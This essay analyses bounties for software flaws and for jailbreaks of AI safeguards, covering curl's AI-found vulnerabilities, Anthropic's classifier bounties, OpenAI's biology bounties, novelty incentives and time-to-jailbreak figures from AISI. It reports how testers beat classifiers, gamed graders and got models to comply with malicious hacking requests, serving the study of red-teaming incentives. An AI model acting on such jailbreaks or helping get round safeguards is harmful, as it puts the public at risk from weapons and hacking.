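Stenberg does not credit the end of the bounty with the improvement, although it left people who only wanted money with no reason to stay. When someone asked him what the project had changed, he replied, under his online name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers of other free software told him that they were seeing the same trend. In *ignore the slop*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that junk reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

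*Actual curl rewrites in rust*, on daniel.haxx.se, reports that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is almost as many as it confirmed in the nearly seven years it paid for them, and it offered no reward for ten of those eleven months. Dozens of flaws were still in the code in 2025, when the low success rate might have suggested that few were left, but hunters needed better tools to find them.

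People evidently don't need a bounty to look for bugs when looking takes little effort. In the formula for pay per finding, the necessary payment falls with the effort of searching, and at some point curiosity or a little recognition is enough. A vulnerability confirmed by a project receives a CVE number, a public identifier that hunters can cite as proof of their work. One hunter spent months trying to obtain one for a curl bug that the project considered harmless. The hunter took the dispute to MITRE, which oversees such appeals and eventually sided with curl. Stenberg declined to speculate about why the number mattered so much to the hunter.

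This is only weak evidence that AI developers could do without paying red teams. Anyone can download curl's code and run a scanner on it, but a thorough attack on a model's safeguards may need special access, expertise in biology and weeks of work. A developer also may not want unpaid strangers to attempt it. Curl's experience is more relevant to the parts of red-teaming that AI can automate.

### Paying for the checking

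Better reports did not make work easier for curl's maintainers, who can dismiss a false report but must fix a real flaw, investigate which versions it affects, and publish a notice. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked hunters to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, as daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws, which Stenberg sees no way to avoid.

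The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, also stopped accepting submissions. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the number of findings and the capacity to deal with them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. An 80/20 split makes much less sense when finding flaws is no longer the hard part and a volunteer has a queue of valid reports with no time to work through them. Node.js, another widely used free software project, paused its own bounty for lack of money, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

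Large companies had similar trouble. Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that on 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". This may be closer to Stenberg's experience than it sounds. If 15% of reports are vulnerabilities, then the vast majority are not, and Stenberg was happy with 15% partly because so many of the rest were useful bug reports. Google was still paying up to $31,337 for a bug, which may have attracted invalid reports, but HackerOne's figures for 2025 suggest that money alone doesn't explain them. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports while curl was being swamped.

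Companies have responded by asking hunters to do more of the checking. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp increase in reports that lack a working demonstration or rely on far-fetched attacks. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a private one in July. Google now wants short Chrome reports that contain a way to reproduce the bug and little else, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google has also cut some individual rewards but expects to pay out more in total, and a complete attack on Chrome can still earn $250,000, according to SecurityWeek.

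These changes make sense for jailbreaks too, since a buyer could check hundreds of them with little effort if each came ready to run. They would help less with claims about dangerous capabilities. If a hunter submits 40 pages of laboratory instructions and says they would work, a biologist has to read them, and AI can produce such pages much faster than biologists can check them.

### A scan that found almost nothing

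During this period, a scan of curl found almost no vulnerabilities. Anthropic had announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws that it would give access only to selected organisations. Someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, nearly all of them real.

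Stenberg saw two possible reasons for the short list. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy bugs for Mythos to find. He also concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He did not think curl was free of flaws, and said more reports had arrived while he was drafting his post.

The Mythos report was better documented than most empty results. It named the parts of the code that the scan had covered, including HTTP/2, a common method of exchanging data with websites. It reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program handles memory that can let an attacker take control. A reader could reasonably have found this reassuring, especially since so many people and tools had already examined the code.

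On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory-safety flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2, which she had found with the company's new scanner. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. The May scan had covered this area of the code, so it missed the flaw unless the flaw was introduced over the summer.

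## Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

An AI developer that hosts its own model can see unsuccessful searches, unlike a project such as curl, because every attempted jailbreak passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic has used these records to estimate how long people spent on its jailbreak bounties, so it is possible to calculate roughly what hunters earn when they rarely succeed.

### Anthropic's prototype

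In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard the company had not yet released. The safeguard consisted of classifiers, models trained to recognise and block harmful questions and answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. They had to find one method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The testers sent in 113 reports over two months, and none contained a method that worked on all ten questions.

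Anthropic estimated that the testers worked for more than 3,000 hours. It scaled its awards to the number of questions answered and paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about working hours. With a single all-or-nothing prize of $15,000, the testers would have earned nothing, because nobody found a universal jailbreak. Even if one of them had won the prize, the group would have earned an average of about $5 an hour.

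The figure of 3,000 hours is also cautious. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Testers therefore earned about $20 an hour on average, with a range of $13 to $29 across that interval. The estimate relies partly on testers' own reports of their hours, which they may have exaggerated.

Without partial awards, testers would therefore have received nothing rather than modest pay. But Anthropic got little of value for some of these awards. In the highest-scoring reports, testers had mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers so long that they scored points through length alone. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five questions. A tester whose answers had half that detail had already earned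 the award and had no financial reason to continue.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so the system that testers failed to break was too strict for Anthropic to sell.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. This time participants faced eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on it.

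Anthropic offered no prize at first, but two days after the launch it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but three individuals and a team of two did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks to be universal and another to be borderline. It then decided to reward the two winners who had missed the announced prizes, which brought the total to $55,000.

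| Test and payment | Total paid | Hours | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, with one all-or-nothing prize | $15,000 | 3,000 | $5 |
| Prototype, as actually paid | $95,000 | 4,720 | $20 |
| Public challenge, announced prizes only | $30,000 | 3,700 | $8 |
| Public challenge, as actually paid | $55,000 | 3,700 | $15 |

Participants earned an average of $15 an hour, but four entries won all the money and everyone else earned nothing. Participants also couldn't have known about the last $25,000 while they were working, so someone deciding whether to spend a weekend on the challenge should have expected about $8 an hour, or less if they thought the other participants were better at it.

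The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the earlier bounty did not, but this is weak evidence about which way of paying works better. Participants in the challenge faced different classifiers that refused far fewer requests, and they could check an answer with the grader immediately, while testers of the prototype in the earlier bounty mostly got one round of feedback and one resubmission per report.

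### Larger rewards and fewer flaws

Anthropic (2025) raised its top reward to $25,000 in May 2025 for another invitation-only test, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of the classifiers, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. It counts an attack as a high-risk flaw if the attack gets at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions.

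| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took its finder 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the total payout, but even the full $35,000 for that flaw would come to only about $20 per hour of testing. The finder presumably received less, because the attack did not get answers to all eight questions.

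Anthropic correctly says the final system had the lowest rate of flaws of any approach it has tested, but one flaw is too few to support a ranking. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one, testers would still find one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the earlier classifiers, they would do so about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

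The comparison with the two-stage system is more worrying. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding an attack that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty hunters had missed a real weakness. The final system may be better, but fewer attempts by the same kind of tester can't rule out that they missed one again.

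For the last two systems, Anthropic offered testers more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and added 5% for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail. This gave testers a reason to improve an answer after it passed, which the prototype's awards had not done. But it also moved the awards closer to all-or-nothing just as full success was becoming rarer.

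Testers also received free access to the model, and some may have wanted only that. Cunningham and colleagues excluded people from their count of attempts if the classifiers blocked 5% or less of their requests, because they might have been using the model for something else. This is a crude way to spot careless testers, who could evade it by sending a few obviously forbidden questions. Still, a developer can learn more from logs of blocked requests than from a report with no findings.

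### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI first set a similar challenge but paid differently. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 in July to the first person to get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with one universal jailbreak. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms in September. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the number of questions to five and dropped the second prize, but kept the first at $25,000.

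In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a continuous private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. In the announcement, OpenAI no longer says that only the first winner gets paid, but it doesn't promise to pay later winners either.

A prize that goes only to the first winner is worth much less to each tester than its stated amount. In the running example, a careful tester has an 8% chance of finding a flaw, so a $25,000 prize is worth $2,000 on average to someone working alone. If 20 equally good testers search independently, one of them will almost certainly find any flaw that exists, but each has only a one-in-20 chance of finding it first. The prize is then worth an average of $125 to each tester, and doubling it to $50,000 raises that to $250. At the $1,500 a day assumed earlier, $125 pays for about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Anthropic's invitation-only bounties offered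 an award for each new jailbreak, so testers could still win after someone else had succeeded.

OpenAI also requires testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the 2025 and April 2026 terms, it covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. This is reasonable, because a published universal jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But it also prevents testers from turning a clever attack into a paper or a conference talk. If a talk were worth $2,000 to the lone tester in the example, losing it would cancel out the expected prize. Testers who fail lose the chance to publish a useful account of what they tried. They may also not know how many rivals they have, or whether one of them has already won.

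OpenAI pays "smaller awards" for partial success at its discretion, and the application page for the GPT-5.5 programme lists awards of anything from $0 to $25,000. A tester who expects to answer three questions out of five therefore can't estimate what the work will earn. Discretion can work in testers' favour, as it did when Anthropic paid an extra $25,000 after its public challenge. But a cautious tester would probably value a discretionary award at well below its average, especially when dealing with a developer for the first time. This matters a lot, because all the money Anthropic paid for jailbreaks in its prototype test went to partial successes.

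### What a higher price means

OpenAI's $50,000 reward doesn't necessarily mean that universal jailbreaks have become scarce, and OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason. The company offered the higher reward for GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6, even though testers could already earn $25,000 for breaking GPT-5.5. Nobody may have succeeded at the old price, too few good testers may have applied, or OpenAI may have found it simpler to offer the same reward for both models. OpenAI didn't disclose in its announcements how many people took part, how long they searched or whether anyone won, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

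OpenAI's other bounties are a further reason for caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the company raised the midpoints of its reward ranges more than fourfold on average for all but the least serious flaws in its software. The increase is not evidence that ChatGPT had run out of ordinary security bugs.

Developers may also have to pay more because testers are scarce. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest that opened in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that fewer people were now able and willing to attack leading models. In Gray Swan's first contest in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a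 day. Participants now have to attack AI agents, which takes much more technical skill. Fredrikson's company sells red-teaming, so he has an interest in making testers sound hard to find, but he also admitted that keeping amateurs engaged had taken a lot of work.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains why the organisers of the second Generative Red Team, a public event for finding flaws in a language model, raised their rewards. Participants had to show that the model's card, the document describing its behaviour and limits, needed changing. After half a day of judging reports, the organisers multiplied the bounty by ten, to $500. They also added a $50 award for a single prompt that made the model violate its card. They reassessed the reports they had received, paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then stopped accepting jailbreaks for the $50 award.

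The organisers pointed out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a participant needs only 100 guesses on average to make it fail. It is much harder to demonstrate that the model fails systematically on a whole category of requests, and they weren't sure anyone had done it. They raised the bounty because good evidence was scarce despite the many individual failures. The notes date from the first day, so they can't show whether the extra money helped.

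### Paying for novelty

Testers who compete for the same bounty may all try the same familiar attacks. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (April 2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed paying red-teamers more for findings that are new as well as harmful. They tested this in two experiments the following year and describe them in a draft paper, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025).

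The first experiment had 521 participants, recruited online, and the second had 554. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B, a small language model, and tried to make it write harassing messages. Software immediately scored every reply for harassment, from 0 to 1. It also measured novelty by comparing the reply's meaning with that of earlier messages. The control group earned a bonus proportional to the harassment score. The other group's bonus was also multiplied by the novelty score.

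In the first experiment, the novelty score ranged from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could not earn more than the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second, it ranged from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group. A reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and was a fifth of the way up the novelty scale would earn 80% of the standard bonus in the control group, 16% in the first experiment's novelty group and 96% in the second's.

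Rehse and colleagues scored each reply by multiplying its harassment by its novelty, then averaged the scores of each participant's best reply from each chat. They had expected the novelty group to do better, but it did worse in both experiments. Its best replies were much less harassing and only slightly more novel. Lower pay can't explain this, because the novelty group was better paid in the second experiment, and the two groups sent similar numbers of messages in both. Many participants found it hard just to get a harassing reply, and having to be original too seems to have made the task too difficult.

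The evidence that the incentive backfired is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The p-values of 0.025 and 0.037 come from one-sided tests for an effect opposite to the one originally predicted. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07. The draft also refers to "over 200 participants", so it is unclear how many recruits the analysis includes.

The novelty group did better when Rehse and colleagues ignored replies below a minimum level of harassment. Its remaining replies were significantly more novel in both experiments, and at some thresholds also had a higher combined score. This suggests paying for novelty only after a finding passes a severity test, though the comparison favors the novelty group because it excludes failures, which that group had more of.

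A severity test would also fix a problem with the formula. In the first experiment, a mild but original insult (0.2 for harassment and 0.8 for novelty) earned as much as a vicious but familiar one. A buyer worried about biological weapons would not want to pay as much for an original way of obtaining harmless information as for a familiar way of obtaining dangerous information. Professional testers with weeks to work might handle two goals better than online recruits who spent about 35 minutes on the whole study.

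### The criticisms and the case for bounties

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports bounties but criticises existing ones as too narrow, secretive and hard to enter. It reports that OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems had rewarded only six flaws, and that recent awards averaged $250, the minimum. The post considers robust systems the most likely explanation, but also suggests that too few people may be looking, or that OpenAI may be rejecting valid reports to save money. It mainly recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. This would help testers estimate their chances of being paid, and it seems possible without revealing dangerous details.

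The post also objects to a rule that a flaw must work at least half the time. OpenAI (2026) applies that rule specifically to attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, so the post overstates how widely the rule applies. The objection is still reasonable for those attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once against 20 users, and a criminal could target thousands.

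OpenAI's public programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, so testers need an invitation to be paid for finding one. OpenAI understandably doesn't want to pay strangers to extract advice about biological weapons, but vetting may exclude people with unusual talents. The best performer at tricking models in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Access to many such people is a strong argument for bounties, and it can be cheap. At $1,500 for an eight-hour day, the 4,720 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's prototype would have cost $885,000. Anthropic paid $95,000 and got the ideas of 183 people. Their hours were probably worth less on average than a hired expert's, and the experts who broke the two-stage system show that a crowd can't replace specialists. But a crowd is a useful addition for about the cost of three careful searches in the running example.

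Bounties could also set a public price for breaking a system. In their 2024 proposal, Rehse and colleagues argue that red-teaming should measure how much skill or money it takes to make a model misbehave. An unclaimed prize, like an unclaimed software bounty, measures this only if people have seriously tried to win it. If a $25,000 prize has an expected value of only $125 to each of 20 rivals, it might go unclaimed because none of them thought it worth an afternoon.

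The testers' hours give a better idea of the price. At the same daily rate, the 30 hours spent finding the one high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final system would cost about $5,600, while all the hours testers spent on that system would cost about $326,000. An attacker who thought like the successful tester might pay close to the lower figure, but one who had to work through everyone else's failed ideas would pay far more. Anthropic published enough to calculate both figures. If OpenAI's $50,000 prize goes unclaimed, outsiders will need similar data to know whether it was hard to win or few people tried.

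## Measuring and rewarding harm that did not happen

A developer that pays for red-teaming every year and suffers no serious misuse will eventually ask what it is getting for the money. Suppose testing cuts the annual chance of serious misuse from 10% to 2%. If the developer cancels it, there is still a 90% chance of no serious misuse in the first year and a 73% chance of none in three years. The savings appear in the next budget, so the decision to cancel will usually look right.

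Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how companies learn to neglect prevention. They spent a decade studying attempts to improve factories and engineering departments, and their title comes from an engineer at a car company. A manager who skips maintenance gets more output straight away, because the machines keep running. Breakdowns become more frequent only months later, when the manager is likely to blame the workers. The company promotes whoever gets the line moving again. One project leader said their own career had advanced this way.

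The chemicals company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Some plants then switched to preventing breakdowns. Their direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not switch. Better-run plants may have switched first, which would exaggerate the benefit. A member of the team behind the programme predicted that managers would take people away as soon as problems declined, and company-wide job cuts did weaken the programme.

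Maintenance teams can point to a falling number of breakdowns. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme helped cut pump failures from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. A developer whose safeguards prevent one catastrophe in 20 years has no comparable decline to show its finance department.

Governments that pay for testing answer to voters, who also seem to undervalue prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although the paper estimates that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. The reward for relief was modest, about half a percentage point of the vote for doubling spending. Voters may not hear about preparedness, in which case publicity would help. Even so, a minister who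 funds AI testing probably can't expect much credit from voters for preventing a disaster.

### Bonuses for a clean record

A buyer who can't see prevention might instead reward people when little harm is recorded. For example, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates from a 2010 survey that 22% of manufacturers rewarded workers for having few or no reported injuries, and that 14% rewarded behaviour such as reporting near misses or suggesting improvements.

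Workers can earn a bonus for few reported injuries by taking more care or by not reporting injuries. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 loses a $100 bonus if anyone reports an injury. If one worker reports a sprained wrist, the other 19 lose a total of $1,900 and will know whom to blame.

Experts and industry officials told GAO that bonuses may suppress injury reports, but GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and neither detected an effect. One relied on nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries at their workplaces, which is a poor way to count concealed injuries. Three other studies found that incentive programmes reduced injuries, but didn't measure how much of the reduction came from people not reporting them.

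In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The bonuses may not have kept anyone quiet, since the fear of reprisals could have been enough. The panel's other main criticism, which is more damaging to the case for such bonuses, was that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant itself was safe. Slips and cuts have little to do with the risk of an explosion. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged the risk of biological misuse by counting rude answers.

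Paying a red team a bonus for a clean report is worse than paying no bonus. In the running example, careless testers submit a clean report 98% of the time and careful ones 92%, so a $10,000 bonus pays careless testers an average of $600 more. It also gives a careful tester who finds a flaw a reason to leave it out, since reporting it would forfeit the $10,000.

Rewarding safety that lasts makes more sense, but it is expensive. Suppose the buyer holds back part of the fee for a year and pays it only if nobody discovers a serious flaw that the tester missed. If a careful tester misses a flaw in 2% of contracts and a careless one in 8%, careful work raises the chance of payment by six percentage points. The buyer then has to hold back $500,000 to make a $30,000 search worthwhile for the tester, which is the same as the minimum payment per finding. But a careful tester collects the held-back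 money in 98% of contracts, compared with 8% under payment per finding, so the buyer pays an average of $490,000 for a $30,000 search.

A $500,000 penalty for a missed flaw would create the same incentive for much less money. The careful tester would expect to lose $10,000 in penalties, so a fee of $40,000 would be enough. But a small firm couldn't pay the penalty. If only half of the missed flaws were discovered within the year, the penalty would also have to rise to $1 million. And the developer would have an awkward amount of influence over which flaws were discovered.

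### Who keeps the count

New York's police keep the crime records used to judge them. Arrest counts encourage officers to record more crime, but since 1994 the city's police chiefs have also questioned precinct commanders about their crime figures at regular meetings known as CompStat, which gives commanders a reason to record less.

The criminologists John Eterno, a retired captain in the force, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers in 2008. More than 100 said that pressure to show falling crime had led to unethical changes in the figures. Some described officers searching online for a lower price for stolen goods, to bring a theft below the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny, a felony. Others described commanders or their aides going to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing a complaint.

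A survey like this can't show how inaccurate the totals were. Former federal prosecutors who reviewed the system for the police commissioner concluded in 2013 that downgrading had appreciably affected some of the figures. However, most of the fall in crime seems to have been real. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared the police figures with records that precinct commanders couldn't edit, such as health department data on killings and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found similar declines.

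A low count of harm is much more useful when whoever keeps it has nothing to gain from a low number. AI developers mostly keep their own records of misuse, and they decide whether a jailbreak is universal or severe enough to count. A developer could downgrade a jailbreak much as a police precinct commander could downgrade a theft, but jailbreaks have no equivalent of the insurance claims that can be used to check theft reports.

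### Payment against a comparison group

Even an honest count of harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the people being paid. Britain tried to allow for this in 2010 with the first social impact bond, at Peterborough prison. In a social impact bond, private investors fund a social programme and get their money back only if it works. Seventeen investors put up about £5 million for charities to support men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. The investors' return depended on whether these men had fewer reconvictions in the following year than similar men leaving other prisons.

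| | Reduction in reconvictions, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Needed for payment on a single group of about 1,000 men | 10% |
| First group | 8.4% |
| Second group | 9.7% |
| Needed for payment on all groups together | 7.5% |
| Both groups together | 9.0% |

Neither group reached 10%, so the investors received nothing until 2017, when the combined result qualified them for repayment with a return of about 3% a year.

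The contract was well designed. Because the investors carried the risk, the charities could pay their staff while the result was still unknown. The contract counted every eligible man who left the prison, whether or not he accepted help, so the charities could not improve their results by choosing the easiest cases. The courts convicted people without regard to the bond.

Investors could do the same for a small red team, which might otherwise search 50 systems carefully and earn nothing. The comparison group would be much harder to arrange. Reconvictions are so common among these men that researchers can detect a drop of around 10% by studying a thousand of them. Suppose that 2% of AI systems suffer a serious incident each year and that careful testing halves this. Researchers would need about 2,300 tested systems and 2,300 untested ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at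 the usual 5% significance level. There are far fewer leading models than that, and developers would be unwise to leave half of them untested for the comparison.

A comparison group can also disappear because other people adopt the idea being tested. The government decided to extend supervision to short-sentence prisoners across the country, which left the Peterborough scheme short of people to compare, so it ended the scheme before a planned third group.

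### Paralysis that isn't polio

Public health officials handle empty results better, by measuring how well they searched. Polio permanently paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects, so the virus can spread for some time with few visible cases. A country that reports no cases therefore needs to show that it would have detected a case if there had been one.

Its doctors therefore report every child under 15 who develops sudden, floppy weakness in a limb (acute flaccid paralysis), whatever they think the cause is. A laboratory tests the child's stool for poliovirus. Other conditions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, cause this paralysis in about one child in 100,000 each year, even where polio is long gone. The World Health Organization (WHO) made that rate its minimum standard for detection and expects countries at higher risk to find at least two in 100,000. It also wants two stool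 samples from at least 80% of the children, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of the paralysis.

A country with 5 million children under 15 should therefore find at least 50 cases of paralysis from causes other than polio each year. If it finds only ten, its doctors are probably missing most paralysed children, and a year with no reported polio is very weak evidence that polio is absent. The same result is convincing if the country finds 55 cases and collects good samples.

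The standard works because doctors find polio and the other causes in the same way. They can't reliably tell at the bedside which one a child has, so they can't report the other cases and neglect polio. The other causes also stay about as common when polio disappears, so doctors still have cases to report. This may help keep their attention from fading, as it does when people search for rare things. Laboratories have a similar check. They record how often the samples contain other gut viruses, and if hardly any do, the samples have probably spoiled on the way.

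A country can have a good national average and still have places where nobody is looking. WHO took Nigeria off its list of countries with endemic polio in September 2015. The following summer, polio paralysed children in Borno, a state where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of many areas. The virus's closest known relative was a strain last seen in Borno in 2011, so it had apparently circulated unnoticed for about five years. A red team would have a similar gap if it searched thoroughly in English but never tried the languages that the safeguards handle worst.

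### Rewards that nobody claims

The campaign against smallpox paid members of the public to report cases and raised the reward as cases became rarer. In India, the reward rose in steps from 50 rupees to 1,000 as the disease disappeared in the mid-1970s. In Bangladesh in 1975, an eight-year-old girl named Bilkisunnessa earned 250 taka for reporting what turned out to be the world's last natural case of the deadlier form of the disease. The last natural case of the milder form occurred in Somalia in October 1977. WHO then offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a new case caught from another person. Nobody had claimed it when WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

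This follows the formula for pay per finding. The payments could stay small because a villager who saw a child with a suspicious rash only had to tell a health worker.

Nobody would have learned much from the unclaimed $1,000 reward if people hadn't known about it. Health workers put up posters, showed people pictures of smallpox and asked whether they had heard of the reward. People also kept reporting rashes, which investigators found to be chickenpox, measles or some other disease. These false alarms showed that people were looking and that their reports were getting through, roughly as reports of paralysis from other causes do for polio.

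Guinea worm programmes copied the idea. Countries pay cash for reports of a case and have raised the amounts as cases became rarer. The parasite, which people catch from drinking water, infected an estimated 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s but only 15 in 2024. Before WHO certifies a country as free of the disease, it must go at least three years without a case while keeping up surveillance, which includes investigating rumours and making sure people know about the reward.

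For an AI bounty, the equivalent evidence is a record of failed attempts like the one Anthropic published for its prototype.

### Hours to a jailbreak

AI testing has no natural equivalent of non-polio paralysis, but testers have started to report how long it takes them to find a jailbreak. The 40-fold increase that AISI reported in 2025 came from comparing two tests. In the first, its experts needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack. In the second, they had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours.

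AISI has since tested newer models' protections against hacking requests. The Decoder reports AISI's result for GPT-5.5, and SC Media reports its results for Claude Fable 5. The most recent result is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests.

| System | What the jailbreak achieved | Time AISI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system from the 2025 comparison | Answers to requests about biological misuse | 10 minutes |
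| Later system from the 2025 comparison | Answers to requests about biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Compliance with every malicious hacking request in the test | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Malicious actions in several steps, using software tools | About 2 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Help with a range of hacking tasks, including long ones | Often within hours |

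Ranking the models from this table would be a mistake. AISI did not get Claude Fable 5 to complete a long malicious task, and it warned that the hours it spent were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. It had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. The models' safeguards also work differently. According to Anthropic, hacking requests that Fable 5's classifiers detect are sent to the older Opus 4.8, so an attacker may still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

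The time to a single success is also a very noisy measurement. Suppose a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour of searching, however long it has already searched. If it succeeds once, after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average time to success runs from about two hours to 277. If AISI's two systems in 2025 had been equally hard to break, the later one would have taken at least 40 times as long by chance only about 2% of the time. The later system was therefore probably harder to break, but the true difference could be far from 40-fold. Real searches are presumably less random, since experts try their best ideas first.

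The same assumption gives a version of the rule of three for searches that fail. If a team spends 60 hours without finding a jailbreak, the buyer can be 95% confident that the team's average time to find one is more than about 20 hours (60 divided by three). This is much more useful than "no jailbreak found", but it holds only if the team works equally hard every hour, and a careless tester who does very little in 60 logged hours would produce the same number.

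Paying testers more when a system takes longer to break would be risky. Testers would have a reason to work slowly, and a developer that wanted an impressive number would have a reason to hire slow testers. The number of hours is most informative when the same team, with the same access, has also broken an earlier system and reported how long that took. This is largely why AISI's 2025 comparison was informative.

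Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, depended heavily on the tester. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than $14,000, which would pay for about 75 hours of an expert's time, yet AISI often needed only hours to find one. OpenAI had shown AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the live decisions of its classifiers, none of which a real attacker would see. FAR.AI's estimate assumes a low-effort attacker who uses its automated toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

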